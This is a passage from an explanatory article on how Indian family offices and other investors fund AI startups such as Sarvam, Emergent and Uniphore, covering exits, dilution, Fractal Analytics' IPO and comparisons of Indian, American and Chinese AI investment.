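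HCLTech, an IT services company, is the only investor Palepu names. The family of its founder, Shiv Nadar, controls it, so a very rich Indian family is indirectly involved in Sarvam's funding. But HCLTech is a listed company that invests its shareholders' money, so a tracker would not normally class it as a family office.

Umesh Sachdev and Ravi Saraogi, who teamed up at IIT Madras, started Uniphore in 2008. The company now builds AI models and applications. In 2025 it raised $260 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion from investors that included the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Both have a commercial reason to invest, since AI companies spend heavily on chips.

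Together, the five companies raised $802 million in these rounds, and Sarvam and Uniphore raised three-quarters of it. If no family office invested in either of those two companies' rounds, family offices supplied at most $98.5 million, or 12% of the total. Corporations, venture funds and individuals supplied the rest.

The split between Indian and foreign money is less certain because the companies don't publish each investor's share. American venture firms led two of the three rounds that Premji Invest and Claypond joined. Creaegis, an Indian firm, led the third, for Emergent, in which SoftBank of Japan and several American funds also invested.

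### What counts as an Indian company

Palepu writes that India's rich are betting on "homegrown" startups. Indians founded Pramaana, Emergent and Flam, but all three companies have a headquarters in California:

| Company | Reported headquarters | Main market |
|---|---|---|
| Pramaana Labs | San Francisco, Palo Alto, or San Francisco and Bengaluru | Regulated industries, with US tax law among its first targets |
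| Emergent | San Francisco and Bengaluru | Strongest in the United States and Europe |
| Flam | San Francisco, or San Francisco and Bengaluru | Half India, half abroad |
| Uniphore | Palo Alto | Not given |
| Sarvam | Bengaluru | Users of Indian languages |

Reports disagree most about where Pramaana is based. Business Today's *AI verification startup Pramaana Labs bags $27 mn seed funding* (2026) places it in San Francisco, and VCCircle's *Pramaana Labs, Tringbox, Karo Sambhav, Personal Touch bag early-stage funding* places it in Palo Alto. Venture Intelligence's *PE-VC Fund Investments* lists both Bengaluru and San Francisco. Mint places Flam in San Francisco, with teams in India and Japan, while Kalinga TV lists two headquarters. A startup with founders in one city and engineers in another may not have a single location.

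None of these reports states the country in which each company is incorporated. SiliconANGLE uses the names Pramaana Labs Inc. and Emergent Labs Inc. Both parent companies are probably American, because "Inc." is a common ending for an American corporation, whereas a private Indian company would normally be "Private Limited". Flam's old accounts in rupees suggest it has an Indian company, but that could be either the parent or a subsidiary.

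A company with an American parent can still provide jobs and build skills in India if most of its engineers work in Bengaluru. Legal control matters more to a government that worries about depending on foreign AI, because American courts and regulators have authority over the parent. Sarvam has the best claim to be Indian in both its workforce and its legal control, though foreign investors may own part of it.

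Palepu defines "Indian AI startup" loosely. He calls Sarvam the second most valuable, presumably after Uniphore, which moved its headquarters to Palo Alto. A stricter rule about headquarters would exclude Uniphore and leave Sarvam tied with Emergent in valuation, if Emergent still qualified.

Classifying Emergent as Indian or foreign would affect totals for Indian companies alone, but not the $760 million, which includes companies abroad. Tracxn's deep-tech figure for 2026 makes sense only if Tracxn treats Emergent as Indian.

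Where a company is incorporated also affects how a family can invest in it. If Emergent's parent is American, a family in India that buys its shares is making an overseas investment, subject to India's limits on sending money abroad, even if the engineers work in Bengaluru.

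## How investors in these companies make or lose money

Young AI companies rarely pay dividends, so their investors make money only by selling their shares for more than they paid. The company may list on a stock exchange, another company may take it over, or an investor may find a private buyer. Until they sell, any profit is an estimate, usually based on the share price in the latest funding round. Families that invested through an SPV usually have to wait for its manager to sell.

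### Ways to sell

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time. The company keeps the money from any new shares it creates. Existing shareholders can sell some of their own shares in the same offering and keep that money. Those who don't can sell on the exchange later, at whatever the price is then.

In a takeover, the buyer usually purchases the whole company, so all the investors sell at once. Reuters' *India's Fractal in talks with up to 25 AI startups for acquisitions* describes one such buyer, the Mumbai company Fractal Analytics, which helps large companies make decisions using data and AI. Fractal looked at about 800 targets in a year and was talking to 20 to 25 of them in November 2026. It prefers to pay $50–100 million and would go up to ₹1,000 crore (about $106 million). A seed investor could do very well at those prices, but the prices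 are far below any unicorn's valuation.

The buyer in a private sale may be a later-stage fund, an existing shareholder or another family. Indian families often buy from a startup's employees. Rohan Paranjpey of Waterfield Advisors told AVCJ, a private equity publication, in 2021 that employees sold through Indian wealth managers because institutions normally demanded a discount. He said such shares carry no special rights, which can matter a lot if the company is later sold for a low price.

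### Dilution and payment order

In the invented funding round described earlier, a family office paid $1.5 million for 150,000 shares. Suppose the company then raises money twice more and the family buys nothing further:

| Round | New shares | Share price | Money raised | All shares after the round | Family's stake | Value of stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 million | $10 | $20 million | 10 million | 1.5% | $1.5 million |
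| Second | 2.5 million | $40 | $100 million | 12.5 million | 1.2% | $6 million |
| Third | 2.5 million | $60 | $150 million | 15 million | 1.0% | $9 million |

The family still has 150,000 shares, but they are a smaller part of the company. This dilution does little harm while the share price rises, but it means that a company's valuation grows faster than the value of its investors' shares. Here the valuation rises ninefold, from $100 million to $900 million, while the value of the family's shares rises sixfold.

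Venture investors usually buy preference shares. In a takeover, these let them take back what they paid before ordinary shareholders, such as founders and staff, receive anything. Investors can instead convert to ordinary shares and take a proportional part of the price, which pays more when the sale price is high. The next table assumes that all investors have this choice and that those in the latest round are paid first.

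| Company sells for | Third-round investors | Second-round investors | First-round investors | Founders and staff | Family office's part of the first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900 million | $150 million | $150 million | $120 million | $480 million | $9 million |
| $600 million | $150 million | $100 million | $70 million | $280 million | $5.25 million |
| $200 million | $150 million | $50 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

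The company has raised $270 million, so a sale for $200 million can't repay every investor in full. If all the shares were ordinary, the family's 1% would be worth $2 million, more than it paid. But later investors are repaid first, so the family loses everything. Some companies rank all their rounds equally. Under those terms, each investor here would recover 74% of its money, and the family would get about $1.1 million.

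A family that bought ordinary shares from staff for $60 each around the time of the third round would get $35 a share in the $600 million sale, while investors in that round would get their $60 back.

Emergent has raised at least $223 million in three rounds. The most Fractal would pay for any company is $106 million. If Emergent sold for that much and its investors had the rights in the example, those in the July round, including Claypond, would recover about 82% of their money. Earlier investors would get nothing. Emergent's actual terms are not public, and such a sale would mean its business had gone badly wrong.

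Preference rights normally end when a company lists. Fractal Analytics converted all its outstanding preference shares into ordinary shares on 23 January 2026, before its IPO, according to its *Abridged Prospectus* (2026). In the example, the family's stake would be worth $6 million if the company listed at a price that valued its existing shares at $600 million, compared with $5.25 million from a takeover at the same price. But the family would still have to find buyers at that price.

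### Fractal's IPO

Fractal raised $313 million in February 2026 and became India's first AI unicorn to go public, as NDTV reported. The issue price was ₹900 a share. Existing shareholders received ₹1,810 crore (64%) of the ₹2,834 crore raised, and the company received the rest, according to its notice to investors, Fractal Analytics (2026).

| Seller | Average cost per share | Shares sold | Part of holding sold | Money received | Issue price divided by cost |
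|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apax Partners (through Quinag Bidco) | ₹173 | 9.8 million | 31% | ₹881 crore | 5.2 |
| TPG | ₹642 | 5 million | 12% | ₹450 crore | 1.4 |
| GLM Family Trust | None (a gift) | 5 million | 19% | ₹450 crore | – |
| Satya Kumari and Rao Venkateswara Remala | ₹2 | 0.3 million | 62% | ₹29.5 crore | 450 |

All four sellers in Fractal's IPO sold at ₹900 a share, so their returns differ only because they paid different prices. Apax and TPG are large private equity firms. The Remalas, who are individuals, made by far the highest multiple but the least money. Manchanda reports in *Fractal IPO to fetch over 5X returns for Apax Partners* that the two co-founders, Srikanth Velamakanni and Pranay Agrawal, sold nothing.

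The GLM Family Trust is the most relevant seller because it holds one Indian family's wealth. Trendlyne's *Onida Electronics Ltd* lists Gulu Mirchandani as its trustee. Mirchandani founded the electronics company Onida and invested ₹2.75 crore in Fractal in 2004, according to StartupTalky's *Gulu Mirchandani’s Early ₹2.75 Crore Bet on AI Turns into ₹2,400+ Crore* (2026). At the issue price, the trust's 26.5 million shares were worth ₹2,383 crore, about 867 times that investment, a return of roughly 36% a year for 22 years. The trust took ₹450 crore in cash, 164 times the investment. This is a rare case in which the dates show a family being as patient as advisers say families are.

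Public investors were less enthusiastic. Fractal had already cut the IPO by more than 40%, from ₹4,900 crore. The issue price was 67 times Fractal's earnings per share for the year to March 2025, while India's Nifty 50 index of large companies traded at about 22 times earnings. On 16 February the shares opened at ₹876 on the National Stock Exchange and ₹900 on the BSE, according to Business Today's *Fractal Analytics make a muted stock market debut* (2026). Entrepreneur India's *Fractal IPO* (2026) reported that they fell about 5–6% that day and settled below the issue price.

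The share price has since ranged from a high of ₹1,119.60 in May to a low of ₹697.20 on 12 October, according to Mint's *Fractal Analytics share price* (2026). In mid-November, a broker's target of ₹1,000 was 27.1% above the share price, according to Financial Express' *Emkay initiates coverage on this pure-play AI stock with 27% upside*. The shares were therefore trading at about ₹787, or 13% below the issue price. The trust's remaining 21.5 million shares were worth about ₹2,405 crore at the May high and ₹1,498 crore at the October low, a fall equal to twice what the trust received in the IPO.

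Fractal's profit more than doubled in the September quarter, and its revenue rose 20%. Buyers in its IPO were still losing money because they had paid a high price for that growth.

Fractal is only a rough guide to what investors in newer AI companies can expect. It is 26 years old, profitable, and mostly sells services to large companies, with products bringing in about 3% of its revenue. At ₹787 a share, Fractal is valued at between three and four times its annualised revenue, whereas investors in Emergent's July round paid 12.5 times. At Fractal's multiple, Emergent would need a little over $400 million of annualised revenue to justify its $1.5 billion valuation, more than three times what it had in July. Investors will often pay more for a software company that is growing quickly, but Claypond benefits from that only if Emergent keeps growing quickly.

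### Gains on paper and gains in cash

Few investors have completed exits from Indian AI companies, so the best evidence of how families fare comes from older startups outside AI, such as Oyo (hotel rooms), Byju's (online lessons) and BluSmart (taxi rides). Similar investors backed these startups, and shares in a private company are just as hard to sell whatever the company does.

Artha made a cash gain when it sold its Oyo stake for almost 200 times what it had paid. Jashank Pohani told CNA that the sale was one of India's first few angel exits, and that until then people had heard about angels investing but not about how they made money. The sale also brought Artha more deals.

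Artha also sold early. In October 2026, about ten years later, Oyo's parent company, Prism, was still planning its IPO and had just halved the new money it wanted to raise, from ₹6,650 crore to ₹3,350 crore, according to Mint's *Over 70% of 2026 IPOs trade above issue price* (2026). Shareholders who kept their shares may eventually have done better than Artha, but they waited much longer.

The Byju's investment was more famous and much less certain. Aarin Capital, which Ranjan Pai and the former Infosys executive Mohandas Pai funded with their own money, committed $9 million to the company in 2013. In August 2021, shortly after a funding round valued Byju's at $16.5 billion, AVCJ reported that Aarin had a paper gain of more than 750 times.

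That multiple can't apply to the whole $9 million. If it did, Aarin's stake would have been worth about $6.75 billion, or 41% of Byju's, but AVCJ also reports that Aarin ranked low among the shareholders. Perhaps Aarin had already sold most of its shares and the multiple applied only to the rest. Or someone may have divided the company's 2021 valuation by its 2013 valuation, which ignores dilution. In the invented example, the same mistake would turn a sixfold gain into a ninefold one.

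Byju's later collapsed and entered insolvency proceedings in 2024. In an insolvency, lenders are paid before all shareholders, including those with preference shares, so any shares Aarin still held probably became worthless. Aarin's return depends on what it sold before then. AVCJ's article doesn't say how much that was, so the 750-times figure should not count as evidence that the Pais made a fortune from Byju's. Any gain on Ranjan Pai's stake in Emergent is also unconfirmed, because its high valuation comes from a recent round and no sale has been reported.

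### BluSmart and the cost of weak checks

BluSmart ran electric taxis that competed with Uber. In April 2025, India's stock market regulator alleged that one of BluSmart's co-founders had misused funds, and the company suspended its service two days later. Pohani told CNA that institutional investors had largely avoided BluSmart and that many of its backers were family offices.

Before investing, a venture firm normally studies a company's contracts and bank records and looks for payments to the founders' other businesses. Afterwards it asks for regular accounts and often a board seat, which few family offices do. These checks might have warned the families about BluSmart, though money can go missing even after careful checks. Pohani's employer manages a fund for other families, so he has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of investing without professionals.

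AVCJ reported in 2021 that some of the first families to invest directly in startups did badly because of adverse selection. Many of the deals they saw had already been turned down by better-informed investors. These families then put money into venture funds and invested in startups alongside them. Hiring an adviser doesn't always solve the problem. People in the industry accused some multi-family offices of charging families for advice while also taking fees from startups that were raising money.

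A family has more to check with an AI company. Debraj Banerjee of the venture firm Fundamentum Frontier Advisors told The New Indian Express that he looks at whether customers' trials turn into lasting contracts and whether computing costs reduce profits as sales grow (*Indian AI startups face valuation scrutiny as global tech stocks slide*, 2026). A family can ask for this information without employing engineers. It would be particularly useful at Emergent, whose annualised revenue depends on how long its subscribers stay.

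### Indian listings in 2026

The average Indian IPO gained 7% on its first day in the year to March 2026, down from 29% the year before, according to ABP Live's *IPO Boom In India* (2026). By mid-March 2026, 66 of the 103 companies that listed on the main exchanges in 2025 were trading below their offer prices.

Buyers have done better since. On 17 November, 70.6% of the companies that had listed in 2026 were above their issue prices, compared with 51% of those from 2025. But the improvement came largely from lower issue prices. An investment banker told Mint that valuations had fallen by 30–40% from 2025. Lower issue prices mean less money for existing shareholders who sell, including families that already own shares in a startup.

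Companies are also shrinking their IPOs. Of the 58 IPOs in the September quarter that included new shares, 32 were cut, by more than 20% on average, according to Mint's *Smaller deal sizes, valuation discipline sustain India’s record IPO rush* (2026). Some venture funds had to accept the smaller deals because they were nearing the end of their terms. A family that holds its shares directly could wait for a better price if it didn't need the cash.

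Investors have been less interested in expensive IPOs and those that sell only existing shareholders' stock, an asset manager said in Business Today's *Jio, BCCL, Tempens, ESDS among top subscribed IPOs of 2026* (2026). Nearly two dozen more IPOs are due in December, so a startup's early backers may find it hard to sell all their shares at once.

### The fall in AI shares

American technology shares fell in the autumn of 2026. The New Indian Express reported that the Nasdaq Composite dropped more than 10% below its record high as investors questioned whether the huge spending on data centres and chips would earn enough. AI was still expensive to develop and use, and the returns were low.

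Falls in the share prices of listed companies affect private companies slowly. A fund considering an Indian AI startup estimates what the company might sell for in several years, partly from the share prices of similar listed companies. If those prices fall, the fund offers less. Karan Mohla of the venture firm B Capital told Mint's *India's startup funding slows as global investors turn cautious* (2026) that listed companies had become the main reference point for valuing startups in later funding rounds.

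Fractal's shares rose while the Nasdaq fell. They closed at ₹713.45 on 20 October, according to Mint's *Fractal Analytics shares* (2026), and were about 10% higher in mid-November. They rose by as much as 12% on 4 November after good quarterly results, which may have offset some of the sell-off's effect.

Tracxn's figures for private valuations are hard to interpret. The New Indian Express reported that the median valuation of Indian AI startups before a series A round fell 55%, to $10.8 million, between the six months to March 2026 and the six months to September. The median valuation after the round, which includes the new money, rose 19% to $27.7 million. At series B, the median was $1.24 billion before the new money and $900 million after it. A company's valuation after a round can't be lower than its valuation before the new money is added, so the two medians must come from different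 groups of companies, and a few large companies could move either one. The data end in September, so they can't show the effect of any later fall in share prices.

Tracxn had recorded 93 funding rounds for Indian AI startups so far in 2026, compared with 165 in all of 2025, while the money raised grew 64%, from $1.12 billion to $1.84 billion. (Tracxn elsewhere put the 2025 total at $643 million, so the two counts must define AI startups differently.) Fewer companies are raising more money, and the number of rounds has been falling all year. A family that backed one of the other startups at the seed stage may find that nobody wants to lead the startup's next round.

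The evidence on family offices' own plans since October is weaker still. Anjan Ray of Navam Capital, which invests in deep tech, suggested in Business Standard's *India's VC funding for startups stays flat at $10.9 billion in 2026* (2026) that family offices and other rich investors were staying out because the Indian stock market was subdued. He called this a hypothesis for why venture funding as a whole had stalled. His explanation doesn't contradict Bloomberg's account of growing investment in AI, since families could be putting less money into startups overall but more of it into AI.

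Ray's reasoning is sound in principle. Suppose a family has ₹85 crore in listed shares and ₹15 crore in startups, and wants no more than 15% of its money in startups. If its listed shares fall by 20%, startups become 18% of the total, and the family has to stop investing in them to return to its limit. But the pressure from Indian shares had eased by mid-November. The Nifty 50 was down about 12% for the year on 3 November and only 3.5% on 18 November. Families with large holdings of American technology shares had more reason to hold back.

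## India's AI investment compared with America's and China's

American AI companies received about 49 times as much private investment as Indian ones between 2013 and 2025, and about 70 times as much in 2025 alone. Both ratios come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which is also the source of Bloomberg's $15 billion and $757 billion figures. Stanford's totals leave out most spending by governments, conglomerates and the big cloud companies. This omission matters a lot for China and increasingly for India.

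### How Stanford counts private AI investment

The data firm Quid compiles Stanford's figures from its database of more than 8 million company profiles. The profiles come mainly from the financial database Capital IQ, and Crunchbase supplies data that Capital IQ lacks. Quid searches the companies' descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". It keeps the companies that have raised more than $1.5 million and sorts them by headquarters location.

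It then adds up their private placements, which the appendix to the Stanford HAI report defines as sales of newly issued shares or debt to a selected group of investors. Buying existing shares from an employee or an early backer does not count. Most of the SPV deals through which Indian families buy into American AI companies are therefore left out of the American total.

Stanford's wider measure, corporate investment, includes takeovers and stock market listings, and reached $581.69 billion worldwide in 2025. Private investment made up $344.66 billion of that. Our World in Data, which republishes the private investment figures, notes that they also exclude companies' own research, their spending on buildings and equipment, public funding, and listed companies. If Microsoft pays for a data centre in India out of its own profits, that spending isn't counted in India's private investment total.

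The report's main text gives 2013 as the starting year for its count of companies' funding, but the appendix gives January 2015. The difference can't matter much, because corporate AI investment worldwide totaled only about $34 billion in 2013 and 2014 combined.

### The country figures

India ranks eighth for the whole period, just behind France, and sixth for 2025.

| | United States | China | India | US figure divided by India's |
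|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2013–25 | $757.27 billion | $131.83 billion | $15.39 billion | 49 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.88 billion | $12.41 billion | $4.09 billion | 70 |
| 2025 investment as a share of GDP | 0.93% | 0.06% | 0.10% | 9 |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2013–25 | 8,909 | 1,766 | 542 | 16 |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | 108 | 18 |

India's $4.09 billion was 1.2% of the world total. Republic World's *Why India Receives Only 1% Of Global Private Investment In AI?* cites a similar share from a report by the Indian research institute ICRIER, which describes India as rich in talent but short of capital.

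The GDP shares use the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 forecasts of that year's GDP, which were about $30.6 trillion for the United States, $19.4 trillion for China and $4.1 trillion for India. As a share of GDP, America's AI investment is about nine times India's, compared with 70 times in dollar terms. India also ranks ahead of China on this measure, but only because so much Chinese AI funding comes from the state.

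India's GDP is uncertain. According to the World Bank's *April 2026 India Development Update Executive Summary* (2026), the government lowered its estimates of nominal GDP in February 2026 after reassessing the size of the informal economy. A smaller GDP makes India's AI investment a slightly larger share of GDP, but even if the economy were 5% smaller than the IMF forecast, the US share would still be about nine times India's.

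Private AI investment grew faster in India than in America in 2025, although the two money ratios, 49 and 70, suggest that India is falling further behind. Mint's *India among top 10 emerging markets in AI readiness* reports a World Bank finding that private AI investment in India rose from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $4.1 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure matches Stanford's, so the 2024 figure probably comes from the same series. American investment grew 160% from about $110 billion, so it fell from roughly 90 times India's in 2024 to about 70 times in 2025.

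The dollar gap between America and India still widened, as American companies received $176 billion more than the year before and Indian companies received $2.9 billion more. India gained much more ground on China, which went from receiving about eight times as much as India to three times as much.

### What a few giant rounds do to the American total

OpenAI raised $40 billion in one funding round in March 2025. The round accounted for 14% of all private AI investment in the United States that year. It was nearly ten times what all Indian AI companies raised in 2025 and more than two and a half times India's total over thirteen years. Without it, the American total for 2025 would have been 60 times India's instead of 70 times.

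Other American rounds that year were smaller but still huge by Indian standards. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September, the coding company Anysphere raised $2.3 billion, and Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in its seed round. These three rounds and OpenAI's made up a fifth of the American total. Excluding all four would lower the ratio to 56, so giant rounds explain part of the gap, but far from all of it.

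Most AI funding rounds are small. Quid counted 5,505 rounds worldwide in 2025 and had the size of 5,181. Of those, 86% were below $50 million and 28 were above $1 billion. The average was $66.5 million, but OpenAI's round alone raised the average by almost $8 million.

The number of newly funded companies is a better guide than total investment to how many founders find investors. In 2025 the United States had 18 times as many of these companies as India, while China had only one and a half times as many as India. The gap in money between the United States and India was almost four times as large as the gap in companies, because American companies raised larger sums, including later rounds for companies that first found investors years ago.

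AI investment in the United States is concentrated in a few states. California received $218 billion in 2025, and Colorado's $19 billion exceeded India's thirteen-year total. More than half of the states received less than $100 million each. Indian founders therefore trail founders in a few American places more than they trail the average American founder, and several have set up headquarters in California.

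### Why the $760 million can't be part of these totals

Tracxn selected the rounds behind the $760 million by the nationality of the investor, while Quid sorts rounds by the location of the company. The same round can therefore appear in one count, in both or in neither:

| Funding round in an AI company | In a Tracxn total for Indian families and angels | In a Stanford country total |
|---|---|---|
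| Indian family office invests in a Bengaluru company | Yes | India |
| Indian family office invests in a San Francisco company | Yes | United States |
| Only foreign funds invest in a Bengaluru company | No | India |
| Only foreign funds invest in a San Francisco company | No | United States |

Dividing $760 million by $4.09 billion gives 19%, but this is not a reliable estimate of families' and angels' share of India's AI investment. The $760 million is for part of 2026, while the $4.09 billion is for 2025. The $760 million also includes investment in companies abroad and probably other investors' money. For the same reasons, subtracting it from the $4.09 billion would not reliably show how much everyone else invested.

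Headlines often confuse the money a country's companies receive with the money its investors put in. Business Today wrote that India "invested just $15 billion", but that is the amount companies in India received from investors anywhere. It would include a SoftBank investment in a Bengaluru company, while a Premji Invest investment in Databricks would count towards the American total. Stanford's own summary could cause the same confusion by describing the United States as "committing 23 times more than China".

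### Why Stanford's figure for India is so much larger than Tracxn's

Stanford puts India's AI investment in 2025 at $4.09 billion, while Tracxn puts it at $643 million, less than a sixth as much. Another Tracxn figure for the same year is $1.12 billion, just over a quarter of Stanford's.

Quid's broad search is probably the main reason. A lender, a delivery company or a software firm can appear in the results because its website mentions machine learning, whereas Tracxn's analysts categorize companies by what they do. By 2025, nearly all technology companies mentioned AI on their websites. Stanford's $4.09 billion would be 39% of the roughly $10.5 billion that Tracxn recorded for all Indian startups that year. That share is high for a country with so few companies building AI models, but quite believable if Stanford's figure includes large companies that only use AI.

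Debt may account for more of the difference. Quid counts newly issued debt as a private placement, and a company can borrow several hundred million dollars at once. Tracxn's startup totals may leave loans out.

The deal counts support the idea that a few large deals explain the difference between Quid's and Tracxn's totals. Tracxn counted 165 funding rounds for Indian AI startups in 2025. Stanford's count of 108 newly funded companies excludes those that had raised money before, so Quid must have found more than 108 rounds, but probably not six times as many as Tracxn. Quid more likely included some large rounds that Tracxn categorized differently. Comparing the two lists of companies would show whether this is right.

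The other possible causes are less likely to explain why Stanford's Indian total is higher. Headquarters could affect how a company such as Uniphore is counted, but Quid should place it in California, which would lower the Indian total. The $1.5 million minimum would also lower the total because it excludes companies.

A broad search is less of a problem when comparing countries, because Quid uses the same search for each one. If it overstates India's total, it presumably overstates America's too. Comparing totals from different databases would be misleading. Stanford's American total is about 445 times Tracxn's Indian one, but most of that gap comes from the difference in definitions.

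### Government money in China and the United States

In China, government guidance funds invest public money to earn a return and advance the state's plans. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that they invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. The AI portion is more than the $131.83 billion of private AI investment that Stanford HAI counts in China from 2013 to 2025.

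Adding guidance funds to China's private investment would reduce the American lead over China from 5.7 times to 2.4 times. The sum is rough because the periods differ, and a few deals may be counted twice since Quid's data include some government investments. But private totals alone clearly understate China's spending, and India's apparent lead over China as a share of GDP disappears once guidance funds are included.

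China plans to spend much more than India. In March 2025 it announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies. NDTV also reports that the Chinese government is preparing to spend around 2 trillion yuan ($300 billion) on data centres over the next five years. China already has far more public computing than India. Stanford HAI counts 85 state-backed AI supercomputers in China in 2025 and two in South Asia.

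The American government has spent comparatively little on AI through contracts and grants, about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024. Private companies supply most of the money, including for data centres. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX plan to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in Stargate, a chain of American data centres, by 2029. As that wide range shows, American promises are uncertain too.

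### What India has spent and what it has promised

India's public spending has hardly begun. The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of ₹10,371 crore, or about $1.1 billion, over five years. Roy and Kushe (2026), in *India’s AI Ecosystem*, took the amounts released so far from a government reply to parliament:

| Financial year | Revised budget | Money released |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | ₹173 crore | ₹21.79 crore |
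| 2025–26 | ₹800 crore | ₹379.15 crore |
| 2026–27, by May 2026 | – | None |

The total released is about ₹401 crore ($42 million), which is 3.9% of the five-year budget and well under half of the government's revised estimate of spending for those two years. Roy and Kushe blame a lack of priorities. They argue that the mission spreads too little money and attention across too many aims by trying to pay for computing, datasets, applications, training and startups all at once.

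The government also launched a ₹1 trillion (about $10.6 billion) research fund in 2025. The fund is almost ten times the size of the IndiaAI Mission, but only part of it will reach AI companies because it supports private research in many fields, including energy and biotechnology. It provides much of its support as low-interest, long-term loans.

India's two richest businessmen have promised far more than the government has. According to NDTV, Gautam Adani and Mukesh Ambani's Reliance Industries have committed about $210 billion to data centres, semiconductors and other AI-related services. International Business Times' *India stays world's fastest-growing economy recording 6.4 pc rise* puts Adani's part at $100 billion by 2035, for large data centres that run on renewable power. That leaves about $110 billion for Reliance.

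Adani's investment would average roughly $10 billion a year, more than twice the private AI investment that Stanford recorded for India in 2025. But the two are different kinds of spending, because most of Adani's money will go into buildings, power supply and equipment. AI startups will benefit only if they rent computing there.

The Tata Group's electronics unit is investing about $12.5 billion in two semiconductor plants, and the group is developing an $11 billion "AI Innovation City" near Mumbai.

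NDTV puts the American cloud companies' announced investments in India at about $45 billion. Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion in December 2025, and a day later Amazon promised over $35 billion by 2030 for logistics as well as AI. Multibagg puts Google's pledge at $15 billion, but it is a weak source because its total for the three companies is smaller than the sum of its own figures. If the $15 billion is right, that leaves only about $12.5 billion of NDTV's total for Amazon, so NDTV presumably counts just the data-centre part of Amazon's plan.

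The pledges can't simply be added together, because a conglomerate and the cloud company renting its building may both announce the same project. Some sources also combine promises with spending. Multibagg, for example, lists $16.4 billion for Indian data centres in 2025 as "deployed / committed".

| Source of money | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese guidance funds, AI companies only | $184 billion (estimate) | 2000–2023 | Invested |
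| Chinese data-centre plan | About $300 billion | Next five years | Planned |
| American government contracts and grants | $20.4 billion | 2013–2024 | Invested |
| Stargate, United States | $100–500 billion | By 2029 | Planned |
| IndiaAI Mission | $1.1 billion | Five years | About $42 million released by May 2026 |
| Adani | $100 billion | By 2035 | Pledged |
| Reliance | About $110 billion | – | Pledged |
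| Google, Amazon and Microsoft in India | About $45 billion | Amazon's part by 2030 | Announced |

Earlier pledges suggest that promised money turns into working data centres slowly. *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem* (Tripathi, Bagui and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies committed about $95 billion to Indian data centres between 2019 and 2025. Capacity nearly tripled, from about 520 megawatts in 2020 to almost 1,500 by mid-2025.

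The data-centre company AirTrunk plans to build 5,000 megawatts in India for $30 billion, or $6 million per megawatt. At that price, the 980 megawatts added since 2020 would have cost about $6 billion, around 6% of the $95 billion committed. The true share is probably higher, because companies may also have spent money on land and half-finished sites, and AirTrunk's price may not include chips. Even at three times that share, most of the money would still have been unspent in mid-2025.

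Power and water could also slow the newer projects. Carnegie Endowment (2026) says large data centres will strain both, as well as the electricity grid. Tripathi and colleagues cite forecasts that capacity will reach 4,500 to 6,500 megawatts by 2030, at least three times the 2025 level.

India had only 1% of the world's installed data-centre capacity in 2025, according to the World Bank's October 2026 report on AI in India, as cited in The Indian Express' *What does the World Bank report say about India’s AI readiness?*. Open's *Artificial Intelligence* cites the World Bank as putting India's share of data centres at about 3%. The figures could both be right if the 3% refers to the number of sites rather than their capacity. Indian data centres would then be about a third of the average size.

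### The case that India needs far more capital

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models spend more on computing than India's investors could supply. OpenAI spent an estimated $16.3 billion on computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Stanford HAI. Sarvam's $345 million, one of the largest sums an Indian AI company has raised, would have covered less than eight days of that spending.

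Family offices can't close a gap of that size. Even by the larger estimate, Indian family offices manage about $30 billion in total, less than OpenAI raised in one round. If they all put a tenth of their holdings into a single Indian laboratory, the $3 billion would last about ten weeks at OpenAI's 2025 rate of spending. The Government of India's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the Economic Survey it published in January 2026, acknowledges that frontier training favours a small set of firms because it takes so much capital, computing and energy.

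Neelkanth Mishra, an executive director at the World Bank, said in Asianet Newsable's *India's tech path* that India does not have enough risk capital at its present level of wealth. Some Indian AI companies struggle to raise even a few hundred million dollars, while the leading companies elsewhere attract tens of billions.

A country without frontier models has to buy access to them or use those that foreign companies publish. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing countries could become dependent on technology they don't control, because a small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese, own the best models. These companies also collect the revenue, and Epoch estimates that around the beginning of 2026 OpenAI was earning about $25 billion a year and Anthropic $19 billion. Open argues that India should use AI widely while protecting itself from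 the concentration of hardware, capital and models in other countries.

Foreign-owned data centres in India would solve only part of this problem. They could give Indian companies faster and perhaps cheaper computing, and the government would have some authority over the sites. But owners such as Microsoft would still decide what to charge and whom to serve.

### The case that applications need much less

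Most companies that use AI don't train frontier models. The World Bank distinguishes three ways a country can benefit from AI: adopting existing tools, adapting them to local needs, and building frontier models. It expects adaptation to bring developing countries the largest gains. Developers can start from published models, such as Llama, Mistral or Qwen, and add local languages, laws and data for a small fraction of what the original model cost to train.

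In one of its examples, an AI weather forecast helped small farmers in the Indian state of Telangana decide what to plant and how much to spend. Some raised their spending by up to a third, and others saved as much as $560 each. A project like this needs good local data and a way to reach farmers, neither of which requires billions of dollars.

Anirudh Damani, managing partner of Artha Venture Fund, told Bloomberg that India still has a cost advantage in supplying software to global companies and in building AI applications and services. A startup can operate for longer on the same funding if it pays engineers in Bengaluru rather than San Francisco.

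Emergent is the best evidence for his view in 2026. It had raised about $93 million by January, and its annualised revenue passed $100 million at around the same time. OpenAI's $40 billion round was about 430 times as large as Emergent's total funding. Emergent's revenue later grew much more slowly, and one successful company doesn't prove a national advantage. But it shows that an application can find paying customers with an amount of funding that Indian and foreign investors can supply together.

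Rediff's *Report Highlights Key Challenges For India's AI Growth* (2026) describes a survey by the think tank The Dialogue of 308 people in Indian AI. Respondents relied heavily on open-source models and complained mainly about a shortage of skilled people and a lack of common data standards. More funding could help with both problems but would not solve either quickly.

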